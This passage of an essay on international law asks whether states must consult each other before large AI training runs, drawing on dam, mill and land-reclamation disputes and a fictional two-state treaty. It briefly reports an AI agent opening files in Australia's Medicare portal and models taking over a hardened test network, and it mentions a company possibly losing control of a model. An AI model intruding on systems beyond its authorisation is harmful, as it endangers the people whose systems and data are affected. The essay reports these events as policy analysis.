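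Just Security raises a different objection, that state responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, while an AI agent's actions may be unpredictable. But it should be enough that the host can foresee the kind of accident, just as the operator of a chemical works can foresee that a valve may fail without knowing which one. The objection is much stronger for abilities that nobody expected, because the host would have to consult before training, when neither government could know about them.

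The host also has an advantage it would lack in a climate case, because AI has no scientific record as authoritative as the successive reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Those reports allowed the Court to call the risk to the climate indisputable. According to Just Security, the UN has announced a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. If this panel reached firm conclusions about a danger, the standard of care would probably rise, as the Court expects it to when knowledge improves.

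Ignorance alone does not excuse a host state. Under the climate opinion, states must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, and whether a significant risk exists is an objective question. This partly closes a gap left in 2015, when the Court did not rule on whether Costa Rica had to consult about its road because Costa Rica had not assessed the road's impact. The Court makes allowances for states that lack the resources to obtain or use such information. A country that supplied only land and electricity to a foreign developer might ask for this allowance, but it could also require access to the developer's tests as a condition of building there.

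Precaution does not require the host state to prove that a model is safe. The Court refused to reverse the burden of proof in Pulp Mills, and Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing it still lacks enough international support. But uncertainty can be a reason to consult. In the MOX Plant case of 2001, in which Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant, the law of the sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks. The tribunal was applying a treaty, so the case does not prove a customary duty, but its reasoning applies well to AI.

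The Rio Declaration's version of precaution calls for cost-effective measures. McGinnis and other critics fear that regulation would delay the large benefits of AI. That objection is fair against a standstill of many months but weak against a notice that a company could prepare from its existing plans.

### Which states to consult

Unlike a dam, which affects the countries along its river, an AI model could do damage almost anywhere. If every government is potentially affected, the host state would have to consult more than 190 of them, and it might reasonably argue that the customary duty was never meant to require consultation on that scale.

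The climate opinion weakens that objection but does not defeat it. The International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent harm applies even though climate change is diffuse. It also allowed states to assess the risk from greenhouse gases through general procedures that cover many activities. By analogy, a host could send one notice to all governments and hold detailed talks only with those that identified a specific danger. Paragraph 299 supports this selection, because consultation must be necessary to determine the right precautions. A country that knows which of its power stations run vulnerable software could help determine them, while one with only a general dislike of AI could not.

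Brunnée reads the opinion to mean that states owe all their duties to prevent environmental harm, including procedural ones, to the international community as a whole. Any state could then complain of a breach, even if it had suffered no injury. This would help small countries that fear a dispute with the host, because others could bring the complaint. But a right to complain that the host consulted nobody is different from a right to be consulted. Brunnée's reading also covers AI only if the environmental rule does.

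States also have a customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. They need not conclude treaties, but the Court requires them to try in good faith to find suitable forms of collective action. The Court based much of its reasoning on the climate being a resource that all states share, so this duty may not extend to AI, even though it may seem a more natural basis for talks among many governments. A private company's model is not a shared resource, although the networks it could damage are closer to being one.

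### What governments and companies do now

If a court applied an existing rule to training runs, an affected state would not have to prove that governments already consult each other about AI. The International Court of Justice took this approach to climate change, relying on its earlier decisions about prevention. If the court instead decided that AI needs a new rule, the affected state would have to show that governments notify each other of training runs because they believe the law requires it. No government is publicly known to have notified another of a planned run.

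Some existing arrangements do give foreign authorities information about models.

| Arrangement | Who informs whom | When | Duty to inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer informs the European Commission | Sometimes before training ends | Yes, under EU law |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | American developer gives a British institute access | After at least the main training, before release | No, the developer volunteers |
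| US-China incident channel | One government informs the other | After an incident | A political commitment |
| Australian Medicare incident | OpenAI informed Australia | After the event, with a delay | None known between states |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring notification of a training run. Article 52 applies to general-purpose models whose training passes a threshold of computation, currently 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Because companies reserve computing power in advance, they may know this before training ends or even begins.

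But the notice comes from a company that wants to sell in Europe, and the host government plays no part in it. The International Court of Justice held in Pulp Mills that information from a company does not replace notice from the state. The Act is better evidence of the EU's market power than of what the EU believes custom already requires. A poorer country with a small market could not obtain the same information by threatening to keep a model out.

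The UK AI Security Institute can test a model, so it learns more than a notice would reveal. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Because an American government body took part, these tests are the closest thing to cooperation between a host and an affected state. But the models had already been trained, and the companies had agreed to the tests voluntarily. When governments describe an arrangement as voluntary, they make it harder to argue later that they were obeying the law. The British government reasoned similarly in 2021, when it treated the non-binding status of the UN's cyber norm as a sign that no customary rule had yet formed.

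In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. This matters more for international law than the other arrangements because the two governments most likely to host the largest training runs would deal with each other directly. However, the incident channel would be used after something has already gone wrong. The dialogue could eventually cover planned runs, but under the 2018 judgment on Bolivia and Chile, even years of such talks would not oblige either side to continue them. The arrangement also gives other countries no right to information.

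The Australian incident shows how poorly existing law covers even a warning after the event. An OpenAI agent opened files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI delayed telling Australia. In a case like this, the company may know about the intrusion well before its government does, so the government's duty under Corfu Channel to warn of known dangers may not arise in time. Opening files also has no obvious physical consequence, which would put it outside the 2001 articles. The host state could close much of this gap by requiring its companies to report foreign intrusions to it immediately and then passing the reports on, but Australia would still have learned nothing before the training run.

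### How strong the case is

An affected state probably could not persuade a court today that custom requires notice of every large training run. It would have to extend the duty to consult beyond the environment and overcome objections from governments that deny even a basic duty of diligence in cyberspace, without any example of one state notifying another about a training run. Much of the scholarship also suggests that custom falls short, since it proposes reforms that would be less necessary if custom already imposed such duties. Sayapin wants due diligence to become a continuous duty to anticipate risks, with information-sharing as a primary obligation, and presents this as a change the law needs. Chesterman proposes a new international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to enforce limits on dangerous AI.

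The case for a duty to consult is much stronger when a training run carries a documented risk of severe physical damage. Suppose a host government's tests of an earlier model suggest that its successor could disable safety systems at chemical plants, and the developer cannot show that it would contain the new model during training. Another country, whose plants use those systems, asks to discuss safeguards. The threatened harm is environmental, the danger begins with training, and the country knows things about its plants that the developer does not. If the host refused to talk at all, it would struggle to show due diligence. A court could rule against it by applying the 2015 and 2025 decisions to new facts, although no court has yet done so.

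A court also needs jurisdiction, which the likely host states may not accept. The General Assembly can avoid this obstacle by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change, because such a request doesn't need the consent of any particular state. The climate opinion came almost 28 months after the request in March 2023. Governments that want notice of the next generation of models would have to negotiate for it while they waited for an opinion.

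## What consulted states have obtained

Governments that want notice of AI training runs will probably have to bargain for it, so it matters how much a state can gain from consultation without a veto. Four disputes over dams, pulp mills and reclaimed land provide some evidence. Spain and Malaysia obtained real changes to their neighbours' projects. Argentina obtained joint monitoring of a mill it had wanted removed, and Egypt still had no agreement with Ethiopia when Ethiopia opened a large dam on the Blue Nile. In each case it is hard to know what the host state would have done without the talks.

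### What France offered Spain

Spain first raised Lake Lanoux with France in 1917, when French officials were planning to divert the lake's water towards the Atlantic. The Arbitral Tribunal's award records that France's position changed a great deal over the next forty years, while Spain's barely changed.

| Date | What France offered | How Spain responded |
|---|---|---|
| From 1917 | Compensation, but no returned water | Asked for notice and a right to agree |
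| May 1953 | Enough returned water for the farmers' actual needs, and compensation | Asked France to wait for a meeting of joint engineers |
| January 1954 | Return of all the diverted water | Complained of serious harm to the valley |
| Late 1955 | At least 20 million cubic metres a year, a joint commission, and access for a Spanish official | Opposed any diversion |
| March 1956 | Returns timed to suit irrigation, and a reserve for very dry years | Refused to discuss amounts and proposed its own scheme |

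The most important change, the move to full return in 1954, began as a French idea rather than a response to Spain. Electricité de France had proposed returning all the water when it applied for the concession in September 1950. The French government believed it owed Spain less, and in 1953 it offered only what the farmers needed. Within eight months of that offer, after Spain had asked it to hold off, the government adopted the company's plan. Spanish pressure probably helped persuade it to do so.

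France also expected a legal benefit from returning all the water. In July 1954 it argued that full return released it from the safeguards in the 1866 agreement, and so from waiting for the engineers, though the tribunal later disagreed. This suggests that France agreed to return the water partly to free itself from the talks. Consultation can therefore produce a concession even from a host that wants to stop consulting.

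France could agree to full return because its project depended more on the lake's height than on its water. It could send an equal volume back to Spain and still keep the electricity.

France's offers of March 1956 would have given Spanish farmers a better water supply than the natural river. France would have sent all the returned water during the irrigation season and less in winter, so that the total balanced over the year. Spain instead proposed a scheme that kept the water in its natural basin. France considered that scheme much less valuable, while Spain claimed that the energy output of the two schemes differed by only ten per cent.

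Spain's refusal makes more sense as a legal strategy than as a way to help its farmers. If Spain had bargained over the amount of water, it might have seemed to accept that France could divert the lake.

### The agreement of 1958

Spain lost the arbitration in November 1957 but still obtained most of what France had offered. Eight months later, the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* turned the main French promises into treaty obligations. Electricité de France had to return as much water as it diverted, and at least 20 million cubic metres a year. Three French and three Spanish commissioners, chaired by a Spaniard for the first year, would supervise the construction and later the flow. An official from the Spanish consulate in Toulouse could enter any of the installations at any time. If the company broke the rules, France had to stop the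 breach and, where necessary, pay for the damage. Disputes would go to arbitration under the two countries' 1929 treaty.

A technical annex addressed practical concerns that Spain had mentioned only briefly in its pleadings. The company had to install its measuring devices in pairs, in case one failed. It would normally return each week's water during the following week, at a rate that varied by no more than ten per cent. In summer it also had to add 70,000 cubic metres a month, because the enlarged lake would lose more water to evaporation. These rules protected Spain better than a general assurance of good intentions would have, because its own commissioners could check whether the company was following them.

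France had already won the right to build, but it still had reason to sign the treaty. The tribunal had treated the French guarantees as part of the scheme it approved, so France would have weakened its legal position by abandoning them. It lost little by writing them into a treaty.

Spain did not obtain a veto, keep the water on its natural course, or get the extra benefits France had offered in March 1956. The preamble to the agreement cites the French proposals of December 1955 but not the later ones, and the agreement provides for no dry-year reserve. The weekly schedule matched returns of water to the lake's natural inflow, not to the needs of the crops.

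The joint commission proposed a new schedule in 1965, and the two governments adopted it in January 1970. The company would start returning water in May and continue until it had returned the year's total. It could reduce the flow to avoid returning too much too soon, but not in July or August. Spain had refused to discuss similar timing in 1956, so the refusal may have delayed better-timed water for Spanish farmers by about a decade.

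### Land reclamation in the Straits of Johor

By the early 2000s, Singapore was reclaiming land in the narrow straits that separate it from Malaysia. Malaysia feared damage to the marine environment and started arbitration on 4 July 2003 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The arbitrators were not yet in place, so in September Malaysia asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for urgent measures.

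According to ITLOS's 2003 order in *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor*, Malaysia asked the arbitrators to fix part of the maritime boundary and to declare that Singapore should have notified and consulted it before starting the works. Malaysia also wanted the works suspended until Singapore had published a proper study, and wanted Singapore to then revise its plans and pay for any damage. It asked ITLOS for an immediate halt to the works near the boundary, full information, a chance to comment, and negotiations.

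Each government blamed the other for the lack of earlier talks. Malaysia complained that it had repeatedly requested a meeting of senior officials, and that Singapore saw no use in one without new facts or arguments from Malaysia. Singapore replied that it was always ready to negotiate once Malaysia explained its concerns in detail, but that Malaysia had never sent the studies it promised. The two governments met in August 2003, after Malaysia had started the arbitration. The talks broke down because Malaysia would not continue while the works went on.

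According to ITLOS's press release, *Order in the Case Concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2003), the judges ruled on 8 October. They unanimously required the two governments to appoint independent experts, who would have a year to study the effects of the works and propose remedies, but they did not order the works to stop. At the hearing, Singapore had promised to share information and to take no irreversible step towards building a stone wall around Area D, the disputed part of the island of Pulau Tekong, before the study was complete. The order made these promises binding. The judges saw no urgency at Tuas, the other disputed site, and prescribed no specific measures there.

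Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs denied that Singapore needed a court to make it cooperate, saying in the *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal* that it had already agreed to a joint study after the August meeting. But that meeting took place only after Malaysia had gone to arbitration. The tribunal's order also set a deadline for the study and kept the shoreline of Area D open to change in the meantime.

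Each government appointed two professors of coastal engineering, and together they hired a Danish consultancy to assist them. Yeo (2005), in *Remarks In Parliament By Singapore Foreign Minister George Yeo On The Settlement*, reported that the four professors unanimously found no major impacts. They identified 57 smaller ones, of which 40 showed up in computer models but would probably be undetectable in the sea. They made seven recommendations for dealing with the rest, and both governments accepted all seven.

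Malaysia and Singapore settled on 26 April 2005, and the arbitrators adopted their agreement as a binding award in *Land Reclamation by Singapore in and around the Straits of Johor* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2005). Singapore agreed to cut a "bite" out of the planned shoreline at Pulau Tekong to widen the neighbouring channel and slow its currents. It also agreed to pay S$300,000 to protect a Malaysian jetty from erosion and 374,400 ringgit to Malaysian fishermen, at a rate that implies 72 recipients. Existing joint committees would monitor the water and wildlife and discuss navigation.

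Malaysia did not stop the reclamation, which continued at both sites, and Singapore kept most of the land it wanted. In the *Transcript of Press Conference by Professor Tommy Koh* (2005), published by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the planning official Cheong Koon Hean explained that the experts had added a "nose" to the shoreline to replace the land lost to the bite. The two governments left the maritime boundary for later negotiations.

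Yeo said Singapore settled because the experts had found no major harm, relations between the countries had improved, and the payments were very small compared with the cost of a full arbitration. He added that Singapore had not yet finished designing the part of the shoreline that the experts wanted to change. Yeo was defending the settlement to his own parliament, so he had reason to make the cost look small, but the terms largely support his account. The joint study alone cost the two governments S$8 million, more than ten times what Singapore agreed to pay Malaysia.

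The better relations make it harder to judge how much the study achieved. Koh, who led Singapore's legal team, said the atmosphere had improved over the previous year and a half, which would be since about October 2003. That month, ITLOS ordered the study and Mahathir Mohamad, who had often quarrelled with Singapore, retired as Malaysia's prime minister. The experts gave the governments a specific shoreline to agree on, but the governments may also have been more willing to agree.

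### The mill at Fray Bentos

Argentina won a ruling that Uruguay should have consulted it properly, but the mill kept running. According to Fromageau's *Sustainable Development, Environmental Impact Assessments and the Obligation to Consult*, Argentina wanted Uruguay to restore the previous situation in practice as well as in law. For Uruguay, this meant dismantling a working mill and losing many jobs and much revenue. Uruguay was prepared to accept a formal ruling, extra environmental measures if the mill needed them, and compensation for any proven damage to the river.

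The outcome was closer to Uruguay's position. The International Court of Justice found no conclusive evidence that the mill had harmed the river, and it treated its finding that Uruguay had breached procedural obligations as sufficient redress. It did not order Uruguay to close the mill or pay compensation.

McIntyre explains in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law* (2011) that the Court could not rule on Argentina's complaints about noise, smells and the spoiled view in this case, because the 1975 Statute did not cover them. Moving the mill would have solved all these problems, while cleaner technology would have solved only some, so Argentina had good reason to care so much about the location. But Uruguay could not make a partial concession on it.

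Pressure outside the courtroom did not change the result either. Protesters blockaded bridges across the river, and Uruguay asked the Court to order an end to the blockades. The Court refused in January 2007 because it saw no urgent need. Six months earlier, it had refused Argentina's request to stop construction. The King of Spain tried to reconcile the two governments in November 2006 but failed. ENCE's withdrawal is weak evidence that consultation works, because the company had its own reasons for withdrawing.

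Argentina's main gain came after the judgment, in which the Court held that both countries had to continue cooperating through CARU, their joint river commission. In July 2010 the two presidents agreed that scientists from both countries would monitor the river and the mill, so Argentina could check the discharges itself instead of relying on Uruguay's figures. Such monitoring would have been more useful during the talks of 2005 and 2006, when scientists could have recorded the river's condition before the mill opened.

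### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

In 2011, Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, which supplies more than half of the Nile water that reaches Egypt. Egypt, which depends on the Nile for almost all its fresh water, wanted Ethiopia to fill the reservoir slowly, guarantee releases during long droughts, and accept a binding way to settle disputes. Sudan, which lies between the two countries, wanted reliable data so that it could run its own dams safely. Ethiopia wanted electricity and refused to accept permanent limits on its use of the river.

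In March 2015 the leaders of the three countries signed a Declaration of Principles in Khartoum. They promised to cooperate on the first filling and to base the rules on joint studies. By 2017 the studies had stalled because the governments could not agree on the baseline for measuring the dam's effects. The declaration also gave Egypt no right to go to court. If negotiations failed, the three countries could request mediation or conciliation only jointly, or refer the matter to their leaders.

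The United States and the World Bank joined the talks in late 2019. Egypt initialled the resulting draft in February 2020, but Ethiopia stayed away from the final meeting. Ethiopia started filling the reservoir that July, and later African Union talks produced no agreement. In 2021 Egypt's president warned that the region would become unstable if anyone took Egypt's water. Ethiopia continued filling the reservoir each rainy season and formally opened the dam in September 2025, with no binding agreement on how to operate it.

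Egypt may have gained a little from the gradual filling, which spread the loss of water over several years. But Ethiopia was still raising the dam wall during that period and could not have stored all the water at once, so it is hard to attribute the gradual filling to the talks. When the dam opened, Egypt still lacked the guarantee for droughts that mattered most to it.

### Conditions that went with change

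The table compares the disputes on the conditions most likely to have affected the results.

| Condition | Lake Lanoux | Straits of Johor | Pulp Mills | Ethiopian dam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the disputed part still open to change? | Yes | Yes, at Pulau Tekong | Less and less, as Uruguay authorised and built the mill | The dam no, its operation yes |
| Could the host divide the issue and concede part of it cheaply? | Yes, by returning other water | Yes, by reshaping the shoreline | Not on the location | Not in a long drought |
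| Could the affected state go to court? | Yes, under a 1929 treaty | Yes, with an order in about three months | Yes, with a judgment after almost four years | Not without Ethiopia's consent |
| Did the two sides establish the facts together? | Engineers met but achieved little | Yes, unanimously | Only after the judgment | Studies stalled |
| Was the host exposed to reprisal? | Yes, along the whole border | Yes, since it bought water from Malaysia | Yes, through bridge blockades | Yes, through diplomatic pressure and threats |
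| What changed? | A great deal | Part of the design | Monitoring | Very little |

Four selected cases cannot prove what caused these results. The selection may make consultation look weaker than it is, because all four cases became serious disputes, while successful consultations often attract little attention. Measuring concessions from a host's opening offer can exaggerate what consultation achieved. France, for example, would seem less generous if one measured its concessions from the company's 1950 proposal instead of the government's 1953 offer.

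With that caution, the clearest difference between the cases is whether the host could give its neighbour what it needed without giving up its own aim. France wanted electricity and Spanish farmers needed water, so a tunnel could satisfy both. Singapore wanted land and Malaysia wanted a wider channel, so the experts could take land from one part of the shoreline and add it to another. Uruguay wanted to keep the mill at Fray Bentos and Argentina wanted it moved, so they could not both get what they wanted. Ethiopia and Egypt could in principle divide water easily, but in a long drought both would want the same water, and Ethiopia has no second river from which to replace it.

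Timing also mattered, although consulted states could still obtain concessions after work had begun. When France made its last offers in March 1956, it had built only a road and a cable car for the works. Singapore had been reclaiming land for years, but had not settled the shoreline that Malaysia most wanted to change. At Fray Bentos, by contrast, each new authorisation made the location harder to reconsider. Even when a concession was still possible, the consulted state did not always obtain it. Ethiopia did not agree to drought releases, although it could have done so even after it finished the dam.

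Going to court helped Malaysia most, because the judges acted quickly and made Singapore keep the disputed shoreline open. Argentina also went to court, but it obtained no interim order and won only after the mill had opened. It is less clear whether the possibility of arbitration helped Spain. France made all its main offers before the two governments agreed to arbitrate, but it knew that Spain could invoke the 1929 treaty.

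Joint fact-finding helped most where the governments disagreed mainly about the facts. It reassured Malaysia about the worst dangers and led to specific improvements, but it also took away Malaysia's argument that Singapore was causing serious and irreversible damage. In Pulp Mills, each side's experts appeared as advocates, so nobody could cross-examine them, and the Court criticised both sides for this. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought the Court could not fully understand the scientific evidence without its own experts. Joint fact-finding would have helped Spain less, because Spain objected to the diversion even if all the water was returned.

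The evidence that fear of reprisal changes a host's mind is weak. The Lac Lanoux tribunal mentioned reprisals only as a reason for France not to cut off the water later, not as the reason for France's offers. Singapore needed good relations with Malaysia but did not stop the works when Malaysia demanded it. Uruguay opened its mill despite the blockades, and Ethiopia filled its reservoir despite Egypt's warnings. Both governments had presented their projects as important to national development, and giving way to open threats might have hurt them more at home than the threats did.

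## A consultation over one training run

Spain and Malaysia gained most where the host had to give up little, and many of the safeguards a government might want for an AI model also require little sacrifice. An invented case, with fictional states, dates and sums of money, shows how consultation could produce them. State A hosts a company that plans a large training run. State B, which has no comparable developer, fears that criminals will use the finished model to attack its hospitals and power grid, or that the company will lose control of the model.

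B's fear has a real basis. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network the institute built as its hardest hacking test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers gave the models a goal but no method, so the models had to devise their own attacks. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

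Customary law probably would not require A to consult B about every large run, so suppose the two states signed a treaty in 2026. It covers runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly the reference point that GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds in South Korean rules and a Chinese framework. B has 60 days to reply to a notice, and the governments then have 60 days to talk. A's law requires a licence for such a run, and the treaty bars A from granting one until the talks end. Either state can go to arbitration, and the arbitrators can suspend the licence if A has violated the procedure. A real host state might well refuse terms this favourable to B.

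### From notice to decision

| Date in 2027 | Step | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The company applies for a licence | Training plan and risk assessment |
| 18 January | A notifies B | Notice, with a summary of the risk assessment |
| 5 March | B replies | Eight requests, each with technical reasons |
| 9 April | A gives provisional answers | Draft reply, with the company's cost estimates |
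| 20–21 April | The governments meet, with two of the company's engineers | Minutes approved by both sides |
| 30 April | A gives its final answers | Letter with reasons for each answer |
| 4 May | The period for talks ends | None |
| 7 May | A licenses the run | Licence, with the agreed changes as conditions |
| 1 June | Pre-training begins | First progress report to B |

According to the notice, there is a 70 percent chance that the model will be able to break into a well-defended corporate network, but the company does not know how the model would perform against hospital equipment. B replies that 140 of its hospitals share one patient-records program, and that its grid operators use control software with manuals only in the national language. Tests in English on an ordinary office network would miss both weaknesses.

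The consultation takes almost four months but does not delay the run, because the company needs until the end of May to install its chips and A's officials review the licence application while they talk to B.

### B's requests

| What B asks for | A's final answer | Effect on the training itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against B's systems and in its languages | Yes, if B builds the test systems | None |
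| B's own evaluators at set checkpoints | Yes, at three points and on A's premises | None, if they test a saved copy |
| Stronger security for the parameters | An outside audit before training starts | None, unless the audit finds a serious flaw |
| Capability levels that trigger a pause | Yes, but at a higher level than B proposed | A pause if the model reaches the level |
| A 12-month hold on release | No, but 30 days' private warning | None |
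| An incident line | Yes, with a warning within 72 hours | None |
| Compensation without proof of fault | Yes, up to $50 million | None |
| Cancellation | No | It would end the run |

Most of these requests concern how people use the model after training or how well they guard it. Only the requests to pause or cancel would affect the training run itself. This helps B a great deal, because A can grant most of the requests and still get the model it wants.

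*Tests on B's systems.* Zero Energy is a good precedent for the test systems. The institute built it with an American security company, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. B could build a similar imitation of a hospital network. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. If B's network takes as long and B starts when the notice arrives in January, the network will be ready in June, well before the company finishes pre-training in September. B may miss the first checkpoint if it waits until the talks end.

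Zero Energy had no human defenders, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. A could fairly say that success on such a network does not prove that the model could shut down a real hospital. B could answer that the institute itself considers its findings a lower bound on what these models can do.

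B wants its own experts to examine the model after pre-training, halfway through reinforcement learning and before release. The closest precedent is the access that American companies give the UK AI Security Institute, but that access has proved fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed that decision.

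The episode suggests that B needs A's promise as well as the company's, because a host government can cut off access that a company might otherwise give. It also suggests that such access is politically possible, since the American government changed its mind within weeks. A gives B's evaluators ten working days at each checkpoint, a short period compared with the American government's voluntary scheme. GCSP describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before release. B's evaluators work on a saved copy in A's offices and take no parameters home. Training continues while they work, so the model may be more capable by the time they report.

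*Security for the parameters.* No government is known to have obtained better protection for a model in another country. Better security should still be one of B's easier requests, because A does not want the model stolen either. A refuses to show B the full audit, which would help a thief, but confirms that the company has fixed every serious flaw. B also asks A to pass on any report of theft. GCSP notes that California's SB 53 already requires companies to report the theft of parameters, so A would be forwarding the kind of information that some governments already collect.

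*Capability levels.* B first proposes that the company pause as soon as the model takes over a test network without help. The company objects that one lucky attempt would stop a very expensive run. They settle on two levels. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the company must tell A, which tells B. If it succeeds in five out of ten, the company must pause until A has reviewed the safeguards and heard B's comments.

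Some developers already work this way on their own. According to GCSP, the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, calls for closer scrutiny as a model crosses defined levels. Two governments agreeing on such levels for a particular run would be new. B should also insist on frequent tests, because a model might cross both levels between two checkpoints. In the Zero Energy results, performance went from complete failure to complete success between one OpenAI model and a later one.

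*Release.* A 12-month hold would give B time to replace the software in its hospitals, but the company would lose most of its early sales. A instead offers 30 days' private warning and a list of the kinds of software at risk. Developers have accepted limits on release before. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (May 2026) described Anthropic's Mythos model as "locked up" because it was too powerful and unpredictable. B could not fix every hospital's software in a month, but it could update the most exposed hospitals and would be less likely to have to take services offline in a rush.

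The United States and China are setting up a channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A's licence therefore requires the company to report to A within 24 hours, which leaves A 48 hours to warn B. The total matches the window of about 72 hours in New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.

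The threshold matters more than the deadline. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the American and Chinese governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. B should press for Triolo's version, because a warning sent after a hospital has shut down comes too late to prevent the harm.

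*Compensation.* Singapore paid Malaysian fishermen without admitting that it had broken the law, and A offers something similar. If B proves that the model caused damage, A will pay up to $50 million, and B does not have to show that A was careless. If A sees a 2 percent chance of paying the full amount, the promise has an expected cost of $1 million. It may be worth little more than that to B, which would have to prove that an attacker used this model and not a competing one.

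B cannot make A cancel the run, because that would amount to a veto. A must still answer the reasons behind the request, and it explains in its letter why it thinks the other safeguards reduce the risk enough. B loses little by asking for cancellation, provided it keeps discussing the rest of the list. Spain made the mistake of refusing to discuss anything else.

### Why A agrees to some requests and refuses others

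A simple calculation explains most of these answers. A government that thinks only of its own interests will accept a change if it costs less than refusing would:

cost of the change < (chance of an adverse ruling × cost of that ruling) + lost reciprocity + lost reputation

Suppose that if A refuses a request, B has a 10 percent chance of winning in arbitration, and that the arbitrators would then suspend the licence long enough to cost A $100 million. The expected legal cost is $10 million. A might also lose the intelligence B shares about hackers, which A values at $10 million. Other countries would trust A's companies a little less, which would cost A another $5 million. Refusal therefore costs A $25 million.

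A accepts the 30 days' warning, which costs about $8 million in delayed sales and staff time, but refuses the 12-month hold, which costs $600 million. At the same odds, the hold would be worth accepting only if an adverse ruling would cost A more than $5.8 billion.

In practice, the odds would differ between the two requests, because a tribunal is more likely to condemn a state for refusing a cheap and effective safeguard than for refusing to give up a year of sales. This makes cheap requests stronger than calculated and expensive ones weaker.

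B's position also depends heavily on what a tribunal can order. In Pulp Mills, Argentina received only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules. The International Court of Justice declined to order Uruguay to guarantee that it would follow the procedure in future, because courts presume that states will act in good faith. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, criticise the Court for artificially separating procedure from substance, which ruled out any stronger remedy.

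If the arbitrators could give B only such a declaration, losing might cost A $5 million instead of $100 million. With a 10 percent chance of losing, A's expected legal cost would fall to $500,000.

| Request | Cost to A | If arbitrators can suspend the licence (refusal costs $25 million) | If they can only declare a breach (refusal costs $15.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days' warning before release | $8 million | A accepts | A accepts |
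| Evaluators at three checkpoints | $20 million | A accepts | A refuses |
| 12-month hold on release | $600 million | A refuses | A refuses |

The weak remedy makes no difference to the least demanding request or the most demanding one, but because of it B loses the evaluators, who might have found something nobody else was looking for. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma made a related point in their Pulp Mills dissent, arguing that proper consultation could have led Uruguay to choose a more suitable site. A declaration years later cannot recover that kind of opportunity.

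B has two ways to get the evaluators back. It could pay for their computers and travel, which would lower A's cost from $20 million to $15 million, just under the cost of refusing. Or it could remind A of the no-harm rule. If the model later damaged B's hospitals, a court might treat the refusal as evidence that A had not taken proper care and order full compensation. A 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion adds $10 million to the cost of refusing, which is enough to change A's answer. But B would have to show that its evaluators would probably have found the danger.

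The figures leave out two difficulties. First, A's decisions involve both the company, which pays for most of the changes, and the government, which worries about arbitration and its reputation. Officials might promise too much at the company's expense, or the company might persuade them to promise too little. Second, B cannot assume that every refusal would cost A $15 million in goodwill. A government that grants six requests can refuse the seventh without much damage to its reputation, so B should decide early which refusal would be hardest for A to defend.

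### Three ways to conduct the same talks

If A behaves as described, B has almost no case about the procedure, because A kept its decision open, put B's requests to the company, and gave reasons when it refused. B would lose on procedure even if it still believed the run was reckless. It could bring a separate claim if the model later caused serious harm, because a state that consults properly must still take proper care. A's record of the talks would then be evidence of how much care it took.

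Now suppose that A meets every deadline but does not seriously consider B's requests. Its letter of 30 April answers all eight with the same sentence about the company's high standards. The company first hears of the requests on 10 May, after it has received its licence. The Arbitral Tribunal in Lac Lanoux held that a host state must do more than take note of complaints, so arbitrators could find a breach. B will have difficulty proving it, because A will claim that its officials considered everything and found nothing worth changing. If A cannot produce a single cost estimate or message to the company, the arbitrators could reasonably infer that nobody considered the requests. They might still hesitate to suspend the licence if the company had already adopted good safeguards on its own, and might order a short second round of talks instead.

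In the bad-faith version, A's minister signs the licence on 12 January, six days before A notifies B. The company starts pre-training on 1 April and calls it a hardware test, while A twice postpones the April meeting. The dates alone would show a breach, because A had decided before it told B anything.

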